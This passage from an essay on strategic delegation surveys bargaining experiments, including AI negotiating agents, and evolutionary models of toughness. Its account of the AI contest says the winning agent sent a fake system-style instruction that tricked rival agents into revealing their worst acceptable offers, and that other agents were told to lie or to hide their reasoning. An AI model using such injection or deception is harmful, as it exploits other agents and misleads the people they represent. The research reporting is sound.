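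People may not reason this way, though. In the ultimatum experiments in Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* (2001), responders with hidden delegates got smaller shares.

The argument also doesn't show that Ann's sales bonus would work if it were secret. Ben's lawyer never has to refuse anything, so Ben gains nothing by secretly softening the contract. But Ann's manager has to make the extra units, and Ann would earn more each time if he didn't. Koçkesen and Ok note that under Katz's result, secret contracts can't change the outcome of a game with only one Nash equilibrium, and the quantity game between Ann and Ben has only one.

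### What people did in the laboratory

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the theory with public contracts. They put 72 students in Berlin into two-firm markets, where each firm had one student as owner and another as manager. The price was 60 minus total output, so the market was Ann and Ben's with outputs doubled and profits quadrupled.

The experiment ran for 15 "years". At the start of each year, each owner chose between paying the manager for profit alone and adding a bonus of 12 for each unit sold, the equivalent of Ann's $6. All four participants saw both contracts, and then each manager chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28. In one version, the same two firms met every year, and managers chose an output four times a year. In the second, managers also chose four times a year, but each firm met a randomly chosen rival every year.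 In the third, the rival also changed every year, but managers chose only once a year.

Theory predicts that every owner will pay the bonus. Owners paid it in 17.8% of cases when rivals stayed the same, in 16.1% when rivals changed and managers chose four times a year, and in 26.7% when managers chose once. When rivals changed and managers chose four times a year, no owner paid it in the last five years.

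When only one owner paid the bonus, that owner's manager should have made 28 units and the other should have cut back to 16. With fixed rivals, they made 24.3 and 23.0 on average. In the other two versions, the manager without a bonus also made more than 20 units, so the bonus didn't get the rival to cut back as predicted.

The working-paper version of *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) compares the earnings that theory predicted for the owners with their actual average earnings.

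| Owner's contract / rival's contract | Theory | Same rival | New rival each year, four choices | New rival each year, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit / profit | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Bonus / profit | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Profit / bonus | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Bonus / bonus | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

In theory, an owner always earns more by offering the sales bonus. In all three versions of the experiment, however, owners earned more with the profit contract whatever the rival did, so they no longer faced a dilemma. The results for cases where both owners offered the bonus are uncertain, because this happened only 13 times in the whole experiment.

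Huck and colleagues thought the owners' willingness to cooperate explained only part of the result. In an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment with changing partners, people cooperated about 22% of the time, and cooperation declined. The owners chose the profit contract far more often than that, and in two versions of the experiment they chose it more often as time went on.

Huck and colleagues think the managers without a bonus were punishing the aggressive ones, perhaps because people dislike earning less than others. The pay tables let them do this at little loss to themselves. Facing a rival who made 28 units, a manager without a bonus earned 33 points by making 16, and 26 by making 24. Choosing 24 meant giving up 7 points, but it reduced the rival manager's earnings by 29. They suggest that the theory might do better if the firms had different costs, since some inequality would then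 be unavoidable.

### What real firms pay for

In 2006, the United States began requiring listed companies to publish details of how they pay their top executives, which few had done before. This made it possible to test the theory on real firms. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, examined whether companies then began paying chief executives for revenue. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the weight on revenue shrinks as the number of competitors grows, because each firm has less influence on the others. Bloomfield therefore expected the change mainly among firms with a large market share, in industries where rivals respond to expansion by cutting back.

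In those industries, about 15% of firms had been paying for revenue, and roughly another 10% began to do so in the first year they had to publish. More than 15% of firms with above-median market shares began, compared with less than 7% of the smaller ones. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries where rivals respond in kind, as Ben did with his price.

Rivals seem to have responded too. When a firm adopted revenue-based pay, its production costs rose by about 5%, which suggests that it was making more. After the rule, a firm's production costs were 2.6% lower when its rivals' reliance on such pay was one standard deviation higher. Bloomfield found no such link before the rule, when the contracts were mostly hidden, as one would expect from Katz's argument. The published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), also reports that profit margins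 fell, as they do when both Ann and Ben pay the bonus.

Owners also have ordinary reasons to tie managers' pay to revenue, and a change in those reasons could produce the same pattern. Bloomfield checked for this and found no similar shift in pay tied to earnings or cash flow, or in how much risk executives bore. Industries are also hard to sort by how rivals respond, so Bloomfield used three measures. The correlations between pay and production are weaker evidence than the timing of the change in pay.

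Other field evidence is less favourable. Chopin's *Executive compensation in oligopolies* estimated how executive pay depended on sales and profits, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions.

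## People and AI systems that bargained through agents

In theory, a delegate helps by being tougher than the person who sent him, as long as the other side can see it. Experimenters have since used people and AI systems as delegates. The delegates often changed the result, but usually for reasons other than visible toughness, and many changed how often the two sides reached a deal.

The simplest experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), about half of proposers offer an even split, and responders often refuse offers below 20% of the money.

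Fershtman and Gneezy let the proposer send a delegate to make the offer. The proposer decided how much the delegate would earn from each possible offer, and so could reward him for making a stingy one. Proposers got a larger share this way, whether using a delegate was required or optional.

Schelling's argument can't explain this. The proposer in an ultimatum game makes one final offer, so a delegate can't commit him any further. Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that people must have another reason to delegate. A likely one is that the delegate takes some of the blame. In later experiments, people punished a harsh decision less when the person responsible had handed it to someone else, even though they understood why he had done so.

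If delegates shield proposers from blame, a proposer could simply pretend to have one. In the *Lying about Delegation* experiment, the proposer could falsely tell the responder that a third person had chosen the offer, and the responder could not check. Proposers made significant use of the lie.

In this experiment, responders with hidden delegates got smaller shares because proposers expected the delegates to accept tough offers more readily than the responders would. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that proposers should expect the opposite.

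### Agents who compete for work

A principal can also look for a delegate who already has the disposition they want. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent* describes an experiment of this kind by Hamman and others, published in 2010. In their game, the recipient could not refuse, so the proposer's side decided how much to give. Proposers could see what each agent had done before, and agents earned a fixed fee for each client.

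In the first five rounds, recipients got about as much as they did without agents. Then the agents who gave little away attracted more and more clients, and the amounts recipients got fell towards what a purely selfish proposer would give. Proposers could bring this about by repeatedly choosing the agents who earned them more, without ordering any agent to be mean.

Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015), in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, found that when proposers had to hire agents from a competitive market and responders could refuse, the agents made significantly higher offers than proposers made for themselves. They attributed this reversal of earlier results to the responder's right to refuse and to the terms on which principals hire agents. For example, an agent who is paid only if the responder accepts has good reason to offer more.

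### When agents break off the talks

People who bargain face to face in a laboratory nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, but real negotiations often break down. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) suggested that the difference arises because real negotiators are usually agents.

In one experiment, a principal had two minutes alone with an agent before the agent went to bargain, and could set a price limit that the agent had to obey. Neither side fully knew at the start what the deal was worth to the other. About 6% of talks failed when the principals bargained in person, compared with roughly 15% when an agent bargained with a single set of instructions.

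The agents' own motives made little difference. Some agents earned a commission, which gave them the same interest as the principal, and others earned a fixed fee, which gave them no interest in the price. Principals made up for the fixed fee by setting tighter limits, and talks failed mainly because of those limits. The agents were therefore more like Schelling's buyer, whose board has authorized only $16,000, than Kirstein's delegate, whose pay makes him hold out.

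In another version, principals and agents could consult four times, and the agent's side got an even bigger share. Overall, the side with an agent did better in the deals that went through, but delegation also meant that more talks ended with nothing for anyone.

Limits can also affect an agent who never reaches them. In the 2022 ultimatum study, the agent had no stake in the result, and the proposer either set a maximum offer, set a minimum offer or suggested an amount. The agents treated a maximum or a minimum much like a suggestion, even when it left them free to offer something else. Suppose Ann has $100 to divide and would like to offer $40, but allows her agent to go as high as $60. The agent will tend to take $60 as a hint about what she wants, and offer more than if she had suggested $40. Responders didn't see these instructions, and the lowest offers they would accept were much the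 same in every version.

### Warm and dominant AI negotiators

Experimenters can run far more negotiations with AI systems than with people. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a contest in which people wrote prompts for AI agents. The first version of their results covers 253 entrants from more than 50 countries and about 120,000 negotiations, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Some negotiations were about a single price, and others covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading one issue for another.

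Vaccaro and colleagues then had a second model rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and a prompt could score high on both. The table shows what their regressions imply for the negotiations over several issues, compared with an agent that scored zero on both traits.

| | Zero on both | Warmth raised to 100 | Dominance raised to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 57% | 73% | no clear change |
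| Points when there is a deal | 1,804 | 61 fewer | 41 more |
| Points on average, with or without a deal | 1,199 | 259 more | no clear change |

Warm agents reached more deals but gave away slightly more in each. They still came out well ahead overall because an agent that fails to agree gets so little. Some of the extra deals were probably hard ones that a colder agent would have lost, which may partly explain why warm agents' deals look a little worse on average. Dominant agents took about 2% more from the deals they made. In negotiations over a single price, warmth again raised the agreement rate, from about 55% to 73%, but neither trait clearly changed the price.

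These effects are small, as the two ratings together explained less than 1% of the differences in points. Entrants wrote their own prompts, so the warm ones may also have been better in other ways.

The 2026 *PNAS* version covers more than 180,000 negotiations and reaches a similar conclusion. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) contrasts two of the entries. One entrant named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to lie, manipulate and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it claimed little value. The other agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else, then use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and did well at reaching deals and claiming value.

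Aggressive bargaining can still work when the gains per deal are large enough to make up for the lost deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people, several language models and Bayesian agents (programs that calculate their offers from explicit probabilities) in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and took the largest share of the gains, even though others often rejected their trades.

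The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro's contest used a trick that has no equivalent among human delegates. Its first message, which looked like a system instruction, asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that nobody would see the answer. Many agents complied, and it then refused anything worse than what they had listed.

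These agents hurt themselves by revealing the worst terms they would actually accept, whereas Schelling's buyer shows the seller a limit below what he would really pay. NegoMate, the overall winner, prepared for each negotiation at length in private reasoning and was instructed to hide that reasoning from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of its rivals.

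### Whose character the agent has

Entrants in the contest chose what kind of negotiator to build, whereas *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) looked at differences that people don't intend. Participants wrote prompts for AI agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry, covering both the buyer's and the seller's role. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked and earned a bonus that rose with the agent's gains.

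Everyone therefore had the same goal, and a participant's own attitude to risk or liking for Toyotas shouldn't have mattered. The AI agents' results varied at least as much as those of people bargaining directly, though they should have been more uniform if the agents had simply pursued the goal. They clustered at an even split and at zero, which is also what a party gets when there is no deal.

Much of the variation depended on who wrote the prompt. Traits such as gender and personality explained about 17% of it, though the AI agents never learned anything about the writer. A numerical summary of the prompt's text explained about 63%. Some effects of gender and personality ran in the opposite direction from those in direct negotiations between people, so the agents didn't simply negotiate as their writers would. Imas and colleagues also found that some people are consistently better than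 others at getting an agent to pursue their goal, and called this skill "machine fluency".

The instructions a party gives a delegate change the split. But people unintentionally put their own dispositions into those instructions, so if Ann wants to send a tougher delegate, she may end up with one more like herself than she planned.

### Deals for real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a trial, described in *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded real belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then traded with each other for a week on the company's messaging system without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

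Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. Everyone else had Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model. People with Opus agents closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent represented the seller and $65 when an Opus agent did.

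So a more capable agent improved both the split and the number of deals. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a similar gap in other tests, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more and weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit. In Anthropic's market, the people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

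The agent's attitude had no such effect. Anthropic found no significant difference between participants who had asked for hard bargaining and those who had asked for a friendly approach, either in how often their items sold or in what they paid as buyers. Sellers who had asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

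That adjustment may remove too much. A high asking price is one of the main instructions a tough seller would give a delegate, and the data don't show whether these sellers asked for more because they were tough or because they had better things to sell. With 69 people who chose their own instructions, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect.

Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with the used-car experiment, where the prompts mattered a lot and Imas and colleagues saw little difference between models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's participants answered questions for less than ten minutes instead of writing prompts, and Anthropic turned their answers into instructions. This may have evened out the differences in skill that Imas and colleagues were measuring.

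### Instructions, stakes and inspection

The third person in Schelling's game could be trusted to answer i because i paid him more, but an AI model told to be ruthless has no use for money and keeps to its instructions only as far as its training makes it. In an example from the Stanford article, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call this a problem of control, meaning that the agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences. They also prove that even if every agent is capable and has exactly its principal's preferences, the principals can lose an arbitrarily large amount because the agents fail to cooperate with each other.

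The stakes have also been small. In the used-car experiment, a participant whose agents took the whole $4,000 in both roles would have earned a $4 bonus. People might write tougher instructions when bargaining over a house or a merger, or they might be more afraid of losing the deal.

The main limitation of these experiments is that few let one side inspect the other's delegate. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer than most, because it varies whether each AI agent knows the other's reservation price, the worst price the other would accept. But that price is the agent's real fallback in the market. Each agent also has a persona, and before every message it writes down a strategy that the other agent never sees. A direct test of Schelling's idea would give one agent the other's complete instructions before the talks begin, along with proof that they are genuine and cannot be changed.

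## Bargainers whose toughness is inherited

People who write prompts for AI agents unintentionally pass on some of their own character, as parents do with their children. People also copy the manner of those they admire without working out what it will earn them. If tough bargainers do better than soft ones, toughness could become common without anyone choosing it.

Economists study inherited toughness with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari proposed in 1992. In this approach, people inherit preferences and can think about how to satisfy them, and their material success, for instance in money, determines which preferences spread. In the direct approach, an animal or a person instead inherits a fixed way of acting, such as always fighting.

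Success is now measured by material payoff instead of original values. Someone who inherits a love of revenge may enjoy taking it, but the trait will spread only if it also leaves him materially better off. *What to Maximize If You Must* allows for traits to spread in several ways. Successful people may have more children who take after them, others may imitate them, or they may take part in a larger share of all deals.

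### A taste for revenge

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, analysed a small ultimatum game in which the proposer can make only two offers. For example, Ann can offer Ben either $50 or $10 out of $100. Some responders care only about money and accept both offers. Others are vengeful and get more satisfaction from rejecting an insulting offer than from receiving $10.

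Suppose Ann can tell which type Ben is, as Güth and Yaari assumed. She offers him $50 if he is vengeful and $10 if he isn't. Both types make the same offers when it is their turn to propose, so vengeful people earn more overall, without ever having to refuse an offer, and their type spreads. Their inherited taste for revenge works like the tough contract Ben could give his lawyer, but it requires no agreement.

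Now suppose Ann knows only how common vengeful responders are. Offering $10 leaves her with $90 if Ben accepts, while offering $50 leaves her with $50 for certain, so she offers $10 whenever fewer than four in nine responders are vengeful. Vengeful responders then get nothing while the others get $10, and in a large population the vengeful type dies out. If more than four in nine are vengeful, every proposer offers $50, both types earn the same, and neither drives out the other.

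Small groups are an exception. Suppose nine people, most of whom care only about money, all play each other once in each role. A vengeful member loses $80 by refusing $10 from each of the eight others. But because nobody plays against himself, he proposes to one more person who will accept $10 than a money-minded member does, which earns him an extra $90. He therefore finishes $10 ahead of the money-minded members. Each refusal costs him $10 and the proposer $90, and in a small group the proposers are his competitors. In a group of eleven, his refusals would cost him $100, and he would fall behind.

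Huck and Oechssler extended this result to populations of any size that live in small groups. But other models of the ultimatum game have proved fragile. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023), a review, attributes the results of two of them to biased mutations, which are random changes in behaviour that lean in one direction.

### Haggling over a lamp

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, let toughness vary by degree, whereas the vengeful responder either refuses or doesn't. They started from experiments suggesting that people become tougher when they have to take a stand against somebody else. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, worked through the model for one seller and one buyer.

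Suppose Ann has a lamp that Ben might buy. It is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Both write down a price. If Ben's price is at least as high as Ann's, he buys the lamp at the midpoint of the two prices.

In the equilibrium the model uses, Ann asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and Ben bids two thirds of his value plus $8.33. If the lamp is worth $20 to her and $80 to him, she asks for $38.33, he bids $61.67, and the price is $50. Because both hold out for a better price, they trade only if the lamp is worth at least $25 more to Ben than to Ann. Each gains $7.03 on average, counting failed talks as zero.

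Now suppose Ann has inherited a tendency to feel, while bargaining, that her things are worth $10 more to her than they really are. Ben can see this about her, but he still doesn't know what the lamp is worth to her. She asks for $7.50 more than before. Ben expects this and bids $2.50 more, so the price rises by $5 to $55. The feeling passes after the sale, and Ann is $5 better off.

Ann loses some deals by being tough. If the lamp were worth only $50 to Ben, a calm Ann would have sold it for $40, but the tough Ann asks for $45.83 and Ben bids $44.17, so there is no sale. The better prices she gets on other deals more than make up for this, raising her average gain to $7.40, but only because Ben adjusts his bids. If he kept bidding as before, toughness would lower her average gain, since her calm price was already the best response to his bids.

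The table shows what Ann and Ben gain on average, by their calm values, if each is either calm or tough by $10.

| | Ben is calm | Ben is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is calm | Ann $7.03, Ben $7.03 | Ann $5.13, Ben $7.40 |
| Ann is tough | Ann $7.40, Ben $5.13 | Ann $5.40, Ben $5.40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two firms that paid for sales. When both sides are tough, the share of meetings that end in a sale falls from 28% to 18%.

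Toughness doesn't grow without limit, because each extra dollar of it makes more deals fail. Ann's most profitable toughness is the difference between $100 and Ben's toughness, divided by nine. This is about $11 if Ben is calm and $10 if he is tough by $10. Heifetz and Segev proved that a population with a wide mix of dispositions settles at a moderate level of toughness like this under many bargaining procedures.

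*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1995) examines the trade-off between sticking to a demand and being flexible. When the size of the sum is certain, the bargainers who survive accept any share of at least half and refuse anything smaller. Someone who insists on 60% gets nothing from them, and they split evenly with each other. When the sum is uncertain, a rigid demand may exceed it, and more flexible bargainers survive. Greedy bargainers can then exploit them, so some talks end in conflict.

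Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that toughness survives in a two-stage bargaining game and may waste almost the whole sum. Poulsen also found that tough responders die out in the ultimatum game unless the proposer can see that they will refuse a low offer.

### Why a small bias nearly always pays

*What to Maximize If You Must* proves that these examples are typical. The reason is easiest to see with the two firms. Ann and Ben each make 10 units and earn $100. If Ann comes to value each sale at 30 cents more than the profit it brings, and Ben knows this, she makes 10.2 units and he makes 9.9.

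If Ben had kept making 10 units, Ann's extra output would have cost her 4 cents. But he makes less, which gains her $1.02, so she ends up 98 cents ahead. If her bias were only 3 cents, the cost would be a hundred times smaller, but the benefit from Ben's reaction would be only about ten times smaller. Mathematicians call the cost second-order and the benefit first-order. So a small enough bias leaves her better off, even if a large one would not.

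The cost is so small because Ann was already making the amount that suited her best, and near a maximum, small changes hardly matter. Ben's output, however, is not at the level that suits Ann best, so even a small change in it affects her noticeably. In symbols, let *x* be Ann's action, *y* Ben's action, *π* her real payoff and *t* the size of her bias. As *t* moves away from zero, her payoff changes at the rate

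(∂*π*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) + (∂*π*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*t*).

The left-hand product is zero, because *x* already maximizes *π* given what Ben does. The right-hand product is zero only if Ben's action doesn't affect Ann's payoff at the margin, or if her bias doesn't change what he does. The theorem shows that almost any slight change to the payoffs or to the kind of bias removes such cases. If the right-hand product is negative, Ann gains from a small bias in the opposite direction.

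According to the theorem, a population of pure payoff-maximizers isn't stable if others can see their preferences, whereas the economists Alchian and Friedman had argued that competition eliminates firms that don't maximize profit. The theorem also covers hired delegates, because it doesn't matter whether the biased preferences belong to Ann or to someone acting for her. The earlier results about managers and sales bonuses are therefore special cases of a result that holds in almost every game of this kind.

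The theorem applies only to games in which each side can change its action by small amounts, as with an output or a price, and payoffs change smoothly. The players must reach an equilibrium that isn't at the edge of what they can choose, and they must see each other's biases exactly. The theorem doesn't cover games with a few separate options, such as the ultimatum game with two offers. It is also little help with long repeated dealings, which typically have so many equilibria that nobody can tell where a small bias will lead. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that evolving preferences can lead to cooperation in every class of games where each player has two options.

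### Spite and kindness

The theorem doesn't determine which biases will spread. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of two people, Ann and Ben, fishing in the same lake, where each one's effort lowers the other's return. If both care only about their own catch, each puts in 4 units of effort and earns 16. If Ann is instead spiteful enough to give up one unit of her own earnings to lower Ben's by more than two, she fishes more, at 4.52 units, and Ben cuts back to 3.87. She then earns 16.02 and he earns 14.98.

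Spite this strong can get started in the population but can't take it over. Two people who both have it earn 14.81 each, less than the 14.98 an ordinary person earns against one of them. The stable level of spite is weaker, and people will give up one unit only if doing so takes more than five from the other. Everyone then earns about 15.6, a little less than if nobody were spiteful.

If each person's effort instead raises the other's return, as in a team, kindness spreads. With everything else unchanged, people come to value the other's gain at a third of their own, and each earns about 46.9, compared with 44.4 if both were selfish. Similarly, owners wanted aggressive managers when the two firms competed on quantity and gentle ones when they competed on price.

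### When others can't see the difference

All of these biases benefit the people who have them because others react to them. Two papers from 2001, one by Ely and Yilankaya and the other by Ok and Vega-Redondo, showed that if nobody can see anyone else's preferences, people who maximize their material payoff prevail. Ann's bias then still lowers her payoff a little but, like a secret contract with a manager, no longer changes what Ben does, because he can react to how common toughness is but not to Ann's own.

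Visible preferences are a strong assumption, because people can gain by faking them. Huck and Oechssler point out that every responder would like to seem vengeful. A selfish person who could fake vengefulness would get the $50 without ever having to refuse money. Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) therefore lets the ability to detect other people's preferences, and to deceive them about one's own, evolve along with the preferences.

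Full visibility causes a different problem for toughness. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that in games with finitely many actions, where every preference is possible and people see each other's preferences, only outcomes that waste nothing are stable. If an outcome is wasteful, newcomers can treat the existing population exactly as its members treat each other, but cooperate fully among themselves. They do as well as the old types when they meet them and better when they meet each other, so they spread. Game theorists call this the "secret handshake". If it worked in the lamp market, it would undermine the wasteful toughness that Heifetz and Segev predict.

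*What to Maximize If You Must* studies an example between full visibility and none, in which people observe each other's bias with some random error. The payoffs are like those of the two firms, except that the products may be only partly alike. Biases still survive if the error has a maximum size, so that a large enough bias can't be mistaken for none. The population settles on a single level of bias. As the products become nearly identical, this level approaches $6 a unit in Ann and Ben's market, the same as the bonus they each ended up paying. Biases also survive if people fail to see each other's preferences in some fraction of their meetings.

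An AI agent could make a commitment visible even if its user's preferences stay hidden. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet at random and can each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Some people are selfish. Others like mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they think the other person probably will. If there are too few of these conditional cooperators, they don't expect others to cooperate, so everybody defects and gets $1.

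Suppose people can act through an AI agent that can only cooperate, and others can see which agent they use. A conditional cooperator who uses one gets cooperation from other conditional cooperators. But selfish people defect against it and get $5 each time, while its user gets nothing. The selfish do better and become more common, until too few conditional cooperators remain for anyone to want the agent. In some cases, the population ends up with fewer conditional cooperators than if the agent had never existed.

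Here, the damage is smaller if people sometimes fail to see which agent the other side is using. The agent is then less useful, so people stop adopting it earlier and fewer conditional cooperators disappear. The damage can also stop if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is free to defect. In one equilibrium, everybody adopts the cooperative agent and both types earn the same, but in others selfish people still become more common. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds more generally that when people choose their partners, neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes are sure to win.

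### People who don't adjust

Visible toughness also fails against someone who ignores it. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object that earlier models assume everyone responds optimally to the other side's preferences. Their model adds people who commit to a fixed action.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' main example has the same payoffs as the lake. Suppose Ben always puts in 4 units of effort, whoever he meets. A spiteful Ann puts in 4.5 units and earns 15.75, less than the 16 she would earn without spite. Ben earns 15, slightly more than if he had cut back. They prove that once people like Ben exist, no strategy is stable in the strict sense. A population with the stable level of spite can't keep out newcomers who always act as the spiteful act toward each other, because the newcomers earn just as much.

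If thinking about the other person's preferences lowers payoffs even slightly, people with a fixed action take over the population, and they play the ordinary selfish equilibrium. But learning a separate habit for each of the many situations people face also lowers payoffs, while one set of preferences can guide a person through all of them. In simulations with two different games, when each habit lowered payoffs enough, the population went back to maximizing preferences that included spite or kindness. Kindness had a slight advantage when harmful and helpful interactions were equally common.

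In these simulations, the penalty per habit had to be at least a hundred times the penalty for reasoning, which DiGiovanni and colleagues admit might look unrealistic. They argue that people incur the penalty for reasoning once but the penalty for habits repeatedly. The same kind of penalty weakens the secret handshake, because treating newcomers and old types differently is more complicated than treating everyone the same, so wasteful preferences might persist.

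They still assume that people know each other's preferences, because people who deal with each other repeatedly can often learn them. A bias may also be a mistaken belief that responds to experience. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) extends the indirect approach to people who learn within a wrong picture of their situation, so that their preferences can adapt to that situation.

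### Changing the rules of trade

If the situation determines which dispositions survive, then changing the rules of trade also changes which ones survive. Heifetz, Segev and Talley tried three such changes in the market where Ann and Ben haggle over the lamp.

The first is a subsidy. Suppose the state pays Ann and Ben $16.67 each whenever they reach a deal, funded by a tax that everyone pays in advance. If nobody were tough, this would be the ideal subsidy. Ann and Ben would trade whenever the lamp was worth more to him than to her, and their joint gain after tax would rise from $14.06 to $16.67, the most that trade can achieve. But a subsidy also raises how much a tough bargainer can win. To get the same result once toughness has adjusted, the state has to double the subsidy to $33.33 each, and toughness then settles at $16.67 instead of $10. Heifetz and colleagues count international aid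 as this kind of subsidy when it depends on settling a conflict, so by their logic, such aid might make the negotiators tougher.

Courts can also refuse to enforce deals that bring too little benefit. In this model, toughness is an advantage only if the average deal is worth less than $33.33 to each side, and under the original rules that average is $25. If courts enforce a sale only when the lamp is worth at least $50 more to Ben than to Ann, the average rises to $33.33 and toughness disappears.

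This leaves Ann and Ben worse off by their calm values, because their average combined gain falls from $10.80 to $8.33. They are better off by the values they hold while bargaining, with a gain that rises from $7.20 to $8.33. The starting figure is lower in this case because a tough bargainer sees less benefit in any given sale. Heifetz and colleagues compare such restrictions to courts that won't enforce grossly one-sided contracts, and to cooling-off periods for door-to-door sales.

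Equal ownership removes toughness without a subsidy or a ban on small deals. Suppose Ann and Ben each own half of the lamp. Both write down a price for the whole lamp, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average of the two prices. Since neither knows whether they will end up buying or selling, neither gains by feeling that the lamp is worth more or less than it is, and toughness falls to zero. The joint gain by their calm values is $16.67, the same as with the doubled subsidy. It is also $16.67 by the values they hold while bargaining, since neither is tough any more. If Ben owns only a quarter of the lamp, toughness is about $2.40 instead of $10.

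People still don't bid their true values under shared ownership. Someone who values the lamp at $90 bids $76.67, and someone who values it at $10 bids $23.33. But both owners adjust their bids by the same formula, so the lamp always goes to the one who values it more. A rule can therefore remove the advantage of a tough disposition, one kind of changed values, without getting people to bid truthfully.

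## Two heirs with a hundred points each, and a test that catches lies

Being tough over the lamp meant wanting a single good more or less than one really did. When there are several goods, a party can also gain by changing how much it wants one compared with another. This can happen under Adjusted Winner, a procedure that the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor designed for two parties. Advocates have recommended it for divorces and border conflicts, and New York University patented it (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015, *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*).

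Each party spreads 100 points over the goods, and each good goes to whoever put more points on it. Each party then adds up the points it put on the goods it won. The party with the higher total hands over goods, or parts of them, until the totals are equal. It starts with the good on which the two bids are closest in proportion, because there it loses the fewest points for each point the other party gains.

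In the estate, Ann puts 70 points on the orchard and 30 on the lake, and Ben puts 50 on each. Ann wins the orchard and has 70 points, and Ben wins the lake and has 50. So Ann has to give up some of the orchard. If she keeps a fraction *p* of it, the totals are equal when

70*p* = 50 + 50(1 − *p*).

This gives 120*p* = 100, so Ann keeps five sixths of the orchard, worth 58.3 points to her. Ben gets the lake and the other sixth, worth 50 + 8.3 = 58.3 points to him.

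Based on the points the parties report, neither envies the other, and no other division would help one without hurting the other. Aziz and colleagues also prove that no other division gives the worse-off party a higher total. Splitting every good in half would give both parties 50, so an honest party always gets at least 50 by its own values, whatever the other does.

### Passing the test with new values

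A party who knows the other's points can gain by lying about their own. *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* (Salame, Pacuit and Parikh, 2005) repeats an example by Brams and Taylor in which two people divide a Matisse and a Picasso. One gives the Matisse 75 points and the Picasso 25, and the other does the reverse. If both are honest, each gets the painting they prefer, worth 75 points to them. If the Matisse lover instead claims 26 for the Matisse and 74 for the Picasso, she still wins the Matisse by a point. But she now seems to have only 26 points against the other's 75, so she also gets about a third of the Picasso as compensation. Her share is worth about 83 points by her true values. If the Picasso lover also tries this, each wins the wrong painting and gets 25.

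Now suppose Ann and Ben have to take a perfect test before their points count, such as a brain scan or, for an AI system, an inspection of its code. It catches anyone whose points differ from their real values, so Ann can't claim to like the lake more than she does.

But she can come to like it more. Suppose her values really change to 51 for the orchard and 49 for the lake. She puts down 51 and 49 and passes. She still outbids Ben on the orchard, by one point, and he still gets the lake. Her total is 51 and his is 50, so she owes him very little:

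51*p* = 50 + 50(1 − *p*), so 101*p* = 100 and *p* = 0.990.

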